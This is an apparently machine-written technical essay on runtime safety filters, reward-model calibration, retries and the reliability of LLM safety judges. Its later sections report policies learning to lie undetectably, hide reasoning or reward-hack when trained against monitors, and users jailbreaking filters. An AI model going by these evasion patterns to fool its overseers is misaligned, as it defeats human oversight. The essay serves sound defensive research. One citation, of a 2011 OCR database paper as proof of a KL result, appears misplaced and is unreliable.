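*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy's standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the average score minus a KL penalty. The reward model's objective is the ranking loss on pairs of answers. In the filter's objective, $t$ is the threshold, $b$ is the share of real traffic that is harmful, $M$ and $F$ are the miss and false-alarm rates, and each $C$ measures how bad one such error is.

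Optimisation makes highly scored answers more common, so the scorer's largest overestimates matter most to the policy, even if they are rare at first. A filter judges each answer separately, so a rare error stays rare unless users retry or the policy trains against the filter. In the earlier example with a good, a fair and a poor answer, the poor one makes up 2% of samples, but best-of-100 returns it 87% of the time. A filter that passes answers scoring above 0.55 would block the fair answers and pass the good and poor ones, so only about 4% of the answers users receive would be poor.

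A scoring error makes a filter fail only if it puts an item on the wrong side of the threshold. If a filter blocks items with an estimated probability of harm above 0.5, it still blocks a dangerous item scored 0.6 instead of 0.99, but it passes one scored 0.49 instead of 0.51. Some errors that are harmless in optimisation make a filter useless. Adding a hundred points to every answer's reward doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects, but a filter with a fixed reward threshold would then pass everything.

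### Why a good ranking can make a bad filter

Training on comparisons, as noted earlier, gives a prompt's scores no fixed zero. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The scores rank the answers to each prompt correctly, but a filter that passes answers scoring above 0.8 passes both answers to prompt A and blocks both answers to prompt B, so it gets half of them wrong. No threshold gets all four right, because the harmful answer to A scores higher than the harmless answer to B. If we add 2.5 to both of B's scores, the loss stays at 0.127 per pair, but any threshold between 1 and 3 now gives a perfect filter. Training on these pairs therefore does not favour the second set of scores over the first.

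*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends calibrating rewards by converting them into probabilities before using them for safety decisions. In this example, the calibration would have to take the prompt into account as well as the reward. If a higher reward always meant a higher probability of being safe, the harmful answer to A would still get a higher probability than the harmless answer to B.

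Changing the training data can remove the cause of the problem. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, gave labellers the option of rejecting every answer and fixed that option's score at 0. A positive score then means that a labeller would more likely accept the answer than reject it. In their experiments, ordinary best-of-n returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at n = 32 as at n = 1. A threshold on the new score cut these failures by 70%, though the task was writing text with the right sentiment, not safety.

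Another option is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this and recommends it because it can improve label quality. Such comparisons should also put scores for different prompts on a common scale, leaving one arbitrary constant for the whole model instead of one for each prompt.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined comparisons with safety labels. They trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For each answer with cost $c(x,y)$, they added this term to the ranking loss:

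$$-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot c(x,y)\big), \qquad s = +1 \text{ if harmful},\ -1 \text{ if harmless}$$

The term is large when a harmful answer has a negative cost or a harmless one has a positive cost, so training moves the boundary between safe and unsafe answers to a cost of zero. In the first of three rounds, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly but ranked only 74.5% of pairs correctly. In the second round, classification accuracy fell to 84.5% while ranking accuracy rose slightly. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a scorer works as a filter.

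### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a filter correctly estimates that an item has probability $p$ of being harmful. Blocking the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is cheaper when $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

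If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking is a 1% chance of harm. So the filter should block an item with a 2% chance of being harmful, even though the item is almost certainly harmless.

This rule applies to the probability of harm in real traffic, which can be very different from the classifier's output. Suppose half the training items are harmful, but only 1 in 10,000 real requests is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is harmful equal the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such an item is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. In real traffic the base-rate odds are 1 to 9,999, and a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the filter should block when the likelihood ratio exceeds 101. In the training data the base-rate odds are even, so a likelihood ratio of 101 gives an output of 99%. The developer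 should therefore set the output threshold at 99% to block requests whose true probability of harm exceeds 1%.

Likelihood ratios also determine the best trade-off that any filter can achieve. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the classical Neyman–Pearson lemma to runtime filters. For a given limit on the miss rate, a test based on the likelihood ratio has the lowest possible false-alarm rate, and no ensemble using the same information can do better. Ray notes that this trade-off may no longer hold once blocking an action changes what an AI agent tries next.

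A developer could instead build the costs into training, by giving harmful items 99 times as much weight in the loss and blocking at an output of 50%. In theory this gives the same rule, because an item with a true probability of 1% then gets an output of 50%. Gans argues for learning accurate probabilities first and applying the costs afterwards. Training usually also penalises complexity, which pulls estimates towards the middle and can erase distinctions that a later change of threshold can't restore. Separating the two steps also lets a developer respond to new costs without retraining. The argument is theoretical, and Gans accepts that building in the costs can be better when people using the probabilities struggle to apply the right threshold.

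Good classifiers do not always give accurate probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards in its tests but had less reliable confidence estimates. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left hardly any room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

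### When harmful requests are rare

If $R$ is the filter's recall, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{b R}{b R + (1-b) F}$$

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and recall is 93%. Only 0.9% of flags are correct at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 16% at a rate of 0.05%. The table shows the results for a million requests, again counting each miss as equal to 99 false alarms.

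| Filter | Misses | False alarms | Correct flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | – | 9,900 |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 7 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10,692 |
| 0.05% false-alarm rate | 7 | 500 | 16% | 1,193 |

By this measure, the filter with a 1% false-alarm rate is worse than no filter, even with perfect recall, because its 9,999 false alarms outweigh the 100 misses it would prevent. The filter with the lower rate would be worth having if it caught more than about 5% of harmful requests. In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lowers recall, but when harm is this rare, even a large loss of recall can be worthwhile.

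The conclusion depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm, as it might for help with a biological weapon, the filter with a 1% false-alarm rate cuts the total harm from 1,000,000 to about 80,000. The filter should then block any request whose true probability of being harmful is above about 0.01%. That is the base rate, so the best rule would block any request that looks more suspicious than average.

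### Mixed scores and safety constraints

Policies are often trained on a single score that combines helpfulness with safety, but this score makes a poor filter. Suppose the score is helpfulness minus harm. A detailed recipe for a poison might have a helpfulness of 5 and a harm of 2, so it scores 3, while a curt refusal with a helpfulness of 1 and no harm scores 1. Any threshold high enough to block the recipe would also block the refusal. Training on this score would also teach the policy to give the recipe. A heavier penalty for harm would correct this, but too heavy a penalty can teach the policy to refuse harmless requests.

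Dai and colleagues asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Labellers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when giving one overall preference. Training then maximised the helpfulness reward $r$ subject to a limit on the average cost $c$, which measures harm. The algorithm still uses a mixed reward, $r - \mu c$, but it raises the weight $\mu$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. Once the policy is safe enough, refusing more therefore adds little to its reward.

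Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Moderate weights improved both goals, but by less than the adjustable weight did. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The constraint was not the only cause, because the later rounds also added new attack prompts.

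#### Limits on averages

A limit on the average can hide rare but severe harm. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Chittepu and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting policy, and can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One version with this weighting produced 97% safe answers, against 93% for Safe RLHF. But the cost model that judged the answers had also supplied the training signal, so these are proxy scores. An independent LLM judge found only a small difference on a separate set of attack prompts, preferring the new method's answer 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9%, and rating the rest as ties.

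*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF lacks a statistical guarantee that the policy satisfies the limit. Another method adds this guarantee, but it can only be as good as the cost model, because the limit applies to the cost model's scores.

#### A constraint needs accurate levels

Like a filter, a constraint depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about images, limiting both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests to 10%. If a scorer overstates a rate by $\delta$, training that settles at a limit of $\varepsilon$ produces a true rate of $\varepsilon - \delta$. The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so settling at the limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible.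 The penalty for refusals therefore kept growing even though the policy refused only about 2% of harmless requests.

Han then used labelled answers to correct the levels in the constraint and its penalty but left the original scores in the main reward. The share of harmful answers to attack prompts was 8.9% with ordinary training, 7.6% with the uncorrected constraint and 4.8% with the corrected one. But refusals on a small set of harmless requests that looked risky rose from 1.3% to 4.0%.

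Another of Han's experiments changed the level of the scores but not their ranking. Han cubed the harm probabilities from a different scorer before using them in the constraint. Cubing turns 0.5 into 0.125 but doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so the AUC stays the same. The constraint appeared to be satisfied from early in training, and the penalty switched off. The policy ended with 12.2% harmful answers, compared with 7.5% with the original probabilities.

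GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the penalty. On a harmful prompt, Han's reward is $1 - (1+\mu)p$, where $\mu$ is the penalty weight and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. The standard deviation of the group's rewards contains the same factor $1+\mu$, so dividing by it removes the factor, and a larger penalty has no effect. In Han's runs, $\mu$ rose above 3 without reducing harm. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe a related problem where changing the weight of one constraint also changes the relative weight of the others. Normalising the parts of the reward separately before combining them avoids both problems.

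#### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, instead of using a weighted sum or a constraint (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A safe answer gets a higher reward if it explains a refusal well or offers a harmless alternative. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time.

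The product still doesn't work as a filter's score, because a low value can mean that an answer is either dangerous or merely useless. A developer who wants to reuse this kind of scorer at runtime should keep the safety score separate.

### When the judge and the policy share a model

A developer may build the judge from the same model as the policy. Shared knowledge could help the judge understand the policy's technical vocabulary or decode its riddles. But if the policy does not recognise something as dangerous, a judge built from the same model may not either.

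The evidence that shared knowledge helps is weak. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested judges on texts written by a Qwen model. On one identification task, a larger judge from the same family scored 0.840, and a judge from another family, DeepSeek, scored 0.857. A judge with exactly the same weights as the writer scored only 51.5% on this task, compared with 73.3% for the DeepSeek judge in the same test. The judge with the same weights was a small model, so its low score may reflect its limited ability more than its relationship to the writer.

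The best case for shared knowledge comes from probes, which use the policy's internal activations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models assess the same factual claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. When the models accepted claims equally often, both accepted 13.3% of false claims according to their text outputs, but only 9.1% according to probes. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. Activations also helped to identify false claims that both models had accepted, with an AUC of 0.82, and one model's activations worked as well as both models'. But on unfamiliar datasets, the AUC fell to about 0.65.

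There is more evidence of shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

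$$e_1 e_2 + \rho \sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 4.2% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A judge from a different family is therefore a weak safeguard unless it is also accurate. Applying this to safety filtering is an inference, because the models assessed fixed factual claims and did not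 judge each other's answers. Gorbett and colleagues suspect errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output.

Even a different kind of scorer may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with models built to return a probability directly, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same mistakes. Combining them in a cascade brought only small gains.

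Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without labels. A developer asks both models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what pairs of models jointly accepted was false, and this check could prove errors in 2% to 11%. For safety, a developer could ask whether an answer is harmful and then whether it is harmless, but this would miss any type of harm that both models consistently judge safe.

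## When is a runtime filter itself optimised against?

A runtime filter that only blocks answers creates almost no optimisation pressure, because it barely changes which answers users receive. Suppose a share $Z$ of the policy's answers passes the filter. Removing the others makes every remaining answer $1/Z$ times as common as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, so the shift is

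$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log \frac{1}{Z}$$

*Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing scanned text in databases, proves that any smaller shift would leave some failing answers.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the latest filter from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of requests. If 99.95% of answers pass, filtering shifts the distribution of answers by 0.0005 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for best-of-16. A harmful answer that the filter misses then becomes only 1.0005 times as common. A filter would have to block 84% of answers to shift the distribution as far as best-of-16.

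The average hides large differences between prompts. If all the blocks fall on one request in a thousand, and half the answers to those requests fail, the shift is 0.69 nats for those requests and zero for the rest. If only one answer in a hundred passes, their shift is 4.6 nats. A large shift matters little if a block ends the exchange, because the user then usually gets no answer. It matters much more if the service tries again.

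### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose 90% of the policy's answers to some prompt are harmful, and the filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. On each attempt, a harmful answer gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, and a harmless one with probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 9.9%. The filter blocks the other 85.6%. If the service makes up to $k$ attempts, the chance that the user receives a harmful answer is

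$$0.045\,\big(1 + 0.856 + \dots + 0.856^{k-1}\big) = 0.045 \times \frac{1-0.856^k}{1-0.856}$$

| Attempts allowed | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 9.9% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 25.6% | 62.7% |
| Unlimited | 31% | 69% | 0% |

Even with unlimited retries, the filter is far safer than no filter, which would give a harmful answer 90% of the time. In every row, 31% of the answers that users receive are harmful, so retrying doesn't make the filter less accurate. Retrying raises the risk by turning refusals into answers, which are much riskier on this prompt. On an ordinary prompt, where perhaps one answer in 10,000 is harmful, unlimited retries raise the chance of a harmful answer only from 5.00 to 5.05 in a million.

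These figures assume that the filter has the same 5% chance of missing each harmful answer, independently of its earlier verdicts, but real errors are often systematic. Suppose instead that the filter misses every harmful answer to 5% of such prompts and catches every harmful answer to the rest. Average recall is still 95%, and one attempt still lets a harmful answer through 4.5% of the time. Unlimited retries no longer raise that figure, but the risk falls entirely on the vulnerable prompts, where users get a harmful answer 90% of the time.

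Systematic errors do more damage when later attempts use information from earlier ones. Suppose the service reports each block to the policy, and the policy's harmful answers then shift towards a kind that the filter misses half the time. Three attempts would let a harmful answer through 60% of the time instead of 11.6%.

Picking the answer with the lowest harm score puts more optimisation pressure on the filter than taking the first answer that passes, because it amounts to best-of-n sampling with the filter as the scorer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could build classifier signals into the sampling of answers. This could make answers safer on average, but the system would then be searching for answers that its own filter scores as least harmful.

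### Developers who tune against the filter

Developers can optimise against a filter without meaning to. If the filter flags too many harmless requests, a team might rewrite the policy's system prompt until flags become rarer, or release the checkpoint that triggers the fewest. In either case, a drop in flags no longer shows that the policy has become safer.

Wahi describes a defect-finding system in which one prompt change raised an LLM judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, without improving the system's precision in identifying defects. Such a change affects every later request, whereas best-of-n affects one answer at a time. People can read the new prompt but may not be able to predict its effects from the wording, since a single line can change behaviour a great deal.

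Choosing between saved versions of a policy is milder if it works like retrying. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines developers with many ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that behaves as they intend. Each idea has a 10% chance of working. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developers train one AI at a time, discard every failure and keep the first that passes, it is aligned with probability

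$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

MacDermott expects training on the test instead to leave the probability near 10%, because a misaligned AI needs to change only slightly to pass. That estimate is a judgement about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

The calculation assumes independent draws, as in the retry example. One reader objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, if there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does, repeating the process until an AI passes gives an aligned one only 10% of the time. Teams also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which is a stronger search than redrawing at random. MacDermott accepts this but points out that, in practice, machine-learning teams overfit much less to validation data than to training data.

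Repeated decisions based on a test's results still leak information about the test, even if nobody trains on it. Wahi therefore recommends a final evaluation set that has played no part in development. New prompts scored by the same judge can show that a team has tuned its system to particular test cases, but a different scorer is needed to show that the system exploits an error the judge makes everywhere.

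### Users who rephrase

A user who rephrases a blocked request changes the prompt as well as the answer, which matters when errors depend on the prompt. In the example where 5% of prompts are vulnerable, retries by the service do not raise the average risk. But if each rephrasing counts as a new prompt with the same 4.5% chance of a harmful answer, ten rephrasings give a 37% chance of at least one harmful answer. A determined user also learns from each block, so the real chance could be higher.

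The evidence from real attackers is more encouraging than this example. People paid by Anthropic to attack Cunningham and colleagues' latest filter made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. It took 30 hours to find, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight. Attackers found serious vulnerabilities at about a quarter of the rate for the company's earlier system, but the true rate could be several times higher because the estimate is based on a single discovery.

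The rate per attempt also understates the danger, because an attacker who finds a working method can reuse and share it. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks that worked across the forbidden questions against a previous two-stage version of the filter, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. An attacker can target any stage of a cascade, and the first stage, which uses little compute, may be the easiest.

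### Training on the filter's verdicts

Training applies the most pressure. It can make a rare answer common, and the change lasts beyond a single conversation.

The results of training against a detector vary with the detector and the training method. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising flagged reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the misbehaviour (cited in Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*). *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training on a lie detector's labels led to honest policies if the detector had high recall or a strong KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. Otherwise, the training often led to undetected lying. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reported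 that a detector penalty combined with a strong enough KL penalty could prevent evasion.

The rewards that Cundy and Gleave chose show why average recall can mislead. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught each lie with the same probability $R$, the average reward for lying would be

$$2(1-R) - R = 2 - 3R$$

Honesty would then earn more reward than lying once recall exceeded one-third. But in the experiments, policies trained with GRPO lied in the great majority of answers whenever recall was below about 70%, probably because the detector's misses were systematic and the policies could learn to tell the lies it tended to miss. Policies trained on a fixed set of answers, rather than on answers they generated themselves, lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall.

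Wong and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by training a 4-billion-parameter policy on programming problems where it could cheat. They simulated monitors with random errors by flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well in training as a real probe and a real LLM judge whose accuracy beforehand had been equal or higher. A policy can learn to exploit a monitor's errors only when they follow a pattern.

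The results also depended on how developers used the verdicts. A weak penalty left the cheating in place, while a stronger one suppressed more of it but put more pressure on the policy to adapt to the monitor. Leaving flagged answers out of training, instead of penalising them, resembles using a filter that only blocks. With probes, this prevented one form of adaptation, but the policy could still exploit the probe's existing errors. With LLM judges, it brought no benefit. In a separate medical question-answering task, combining easier problems, a lower threshold and a more capable judge cut reward hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole.

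A runtime filter can also lose accuracy when the reward comes from a different judge, because hacks can transfer between judges. In the programming task, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge that supplied the penalty and by 30 to 34% for three judges not used in training. These judges were used to detect cheating, not dangerous content, so applying the result to safety filters is an inference.

### Should the filter stay out of the training reward?

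Suppose a policy gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 dangerous requests, and the runtime filter catches 38 of them. If training on the filter's verdicts removes those 38, users still receive two harmful answers. The filter now catches nothing, so a lack of flags is no longer evidence of safety. If training instead replaces some of the 38 with harmful answers that the filter misses, users are worse off than before training.

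This is the main argument for keeping the filter out of training. MacDermott concludes that developers should use misalignment detectors for validation and not for training. The argument is stronger for scorers that read a policy's internal activations. A reader of Nanda's *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) pointed out that developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning and the activations, but those who train on the activations may have nothing independent left to check.

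Holding back a good safety signal from training also has a drawback, because the policy then produces more harmful answers and only the filter can stop them. Training on the signal may reduce the harm that the filter misses as well as the harm it catches. When Lee and colleagues trained policies on a safety judge's probabilities, harmful answers that the judge confidently accepted became rarer. If the same happened in the example, users would receive fewer than two harmful answers.

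The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a large benefit from using a guard to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. The same family of guards is also offered for runtime filtering. When the guard's verdict was the only reward, a separate classifier, WildGuard, rated every answer safe, but the policy refused 96.6% of requests. Adding a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals solved most of this problem. By WildGuard's measure, training with the combined reward raised safe answers from 64.7% to 98.1% and cut refusals from 12.9% to 5.3%.

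A larger LLM judge gave less favourable results, with the share of answers rated safe rising from 47.5% to 86.5%. The team did not use Qwen3Guard for these tests, in case the policy had learned to exploit it. The policy became much safer according to both scorers, but their results do not show how many of the remaining harmful answers Qwen3Guard would catch at runtime.

Nanda argues against ruling out activations as a training signal in advance, because all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and experiments should determine whether activations are a worse choice than outputs. Nanda is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, which could eventually produce a policy that no probe can read.

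*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested training against probes on policies of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Policies trained against fixed probes passed them but still complied with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful compliance fell sharply, and one policy's score on an honesty test rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards. Their AUC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training, and their AUC for dishonesty had hardly changed.

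This is evidence against a complete ban on training with such signals, though the optimisation was mild by the standards of a large developer. Much of the improvement in harmlessness also came from garbled or evasive text, with almost no clear refusals. The researchers did not try attacks designed to defeat this kind of training.

Developers can train on some safety signals and hold others back. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the one used in training. In the example, suppose a separate judge supplies the reward and training removes the 38 harmful answers it catches, leaving two. A runtime filter with 95% recall and errors independent of the judge's would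 let through 0.1 harmful answers on average. If its errors overlapped with the judge's so much that it caught only half of the remaining answers, it would let through one.

The value of a held-out filter, which takes no part in training the policy, depends on how well it performs on the trained policy's answers. Its accuracy before that training is a poor guide. A developer can measure its performance by having people label a sample of the trained policy's answers, then comparing the filter's recall on them with its recall on answers from before training. A large drop would be a sign that the filter shares errors with the judge that supplied the reward.

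## How accurate are LLM judges at deciding what is unsafe?

The best safety judges are right more than nine times in ten on ordinary test sets, but some do little better than guessing on answers that another judge has already flagged. Verdicts also change with the style of an answer and the wording of the rules.

### Accuracy on different kinds of answer

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models, including one from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. All four were trained specifically to judge safety, which makes them closer to fast classifiers than to general-purpose judges. The test used 100 answers, half of them labelled harmful by a majority of three human annotators. Another language model then rewrote the answers as bullet lists, news reports or stories without changing their content. A person who labelled the rewritten answers agreed with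 the original labels at least 99% of the time, so a reliable judge should also have kept its verdicts.

| Judge | Accuracy, original → story | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83% → 75% | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% → 63% | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% → 90% | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |
| WildGuard | 93% → 91% | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |

The story style tripled the HarmBench judge's miss rate. Three of the judges also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so the style mainly made them more lenient, and a lower threshold for flagging answers might catch some of those they missed. Bullet lists slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The sample is small, and WildGuard's extra misses were five answers. Deliberate changes to the answers did far more damage than style did, and could make a judge pass every harmful answer.

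The lowest accuracy figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, either directly or using one of four attack methods. People rated the answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then tested four safety judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, and the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. For one judge and one policy, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so changing the threshold would not have helped much.

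However, these answers are far from typical. Most attempts produced refusals or irrelevant text, so to save labelling effort the researchers kept only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of these (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, though the paper swaps the two percentages. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call every answer in the balanced test harmful and score 50%, however accurate it was on ordinary traffic. The audit therefore measures how well judges can tell StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false ones. The second stage of a cascade performs a similar task, since it receives only what the first stage has flagged.

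The same audit found that a judge's false alarms can make attacks that use repeated sampling look more successful than they are. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and a standard evaluation counts it as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for wrong flags and the lowest afterwards.

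A more capable judge did much better in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator separately labelled 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.86 for whether an answer provided usable harmful content. If both annotators called half the answers harmful, they would have agreed on 93% of them. Only one annotator was human, but the sample was not limited to answers that another judge had flagged.

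Judges also differ in the errors they make. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety judges on answers in Chinese. None had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms, though other models supplied many of the reference labels.

### Rewording the rules

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge using 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. The judge assessed six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. Some prompts also reversed the safety ranking of two other models.

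Most of this variation came from rephrasing rather than from larger changes, such as asking the judge to assess each claim separately. The share of answers rated harmful varied between prompts by 39.6 percentage points for copyright, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. For chemical and biological requests it varied by 4.3 points, which is still large compared with the average rate of 5.5%. It did not vary for harassment, because the judge rated none of those answers harmful. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which prompt gave the right ratings.

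Some of these differences might have appeared even if Zhang had run the same prompt twice. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), where "policy" means the rules, separates the effect of wording from this rerun noise. In its test, a judge reads a record of what an AI agent did during a task and assesses it three times with an identical prompt, at a setting meant to make its output repeatable. Rerun noise is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts.

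Next, a language model rewrites the rules without changing their meaning. It restructures sentences, substitutes synonyms, or moves the exceptions to the front. Three people compare each rewrite with the original on six points, including the scope of the rules, their exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation. Weng and colleagues kept a rewrite only if all three people found no difference on any point. The judge then assesses the same record under the reworded rules, and the effect of wording is

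$$\text{extra flips} = P(\text{verdict changes after rewording}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a rerun})$$

A judge that ignored the rules completely would pass this part of the test. Weng and colleagues therefore also replace strict rules with lenient ones, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". This should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe, and almost none from safe to unsafe.

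The last step is to check whether verdicts change mainly on ambiguous cases. One of the benchmarks has a strict and a lenient human label for every case, and a case counts as clear if the two labels match.

| Judge | Rerun noise | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient rules | Share of flips on clear cases after equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
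| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond rerun noise. Restructuring the sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's, though that judge often failed to return a readable verdict. Switching from strict to lenient rules changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and only one of these changes went from safe to unsafe. The judges clearly respond to the rules, but some changed more than twice as many verdicts as others after the same switch, so they can't all have responded by the right amount.

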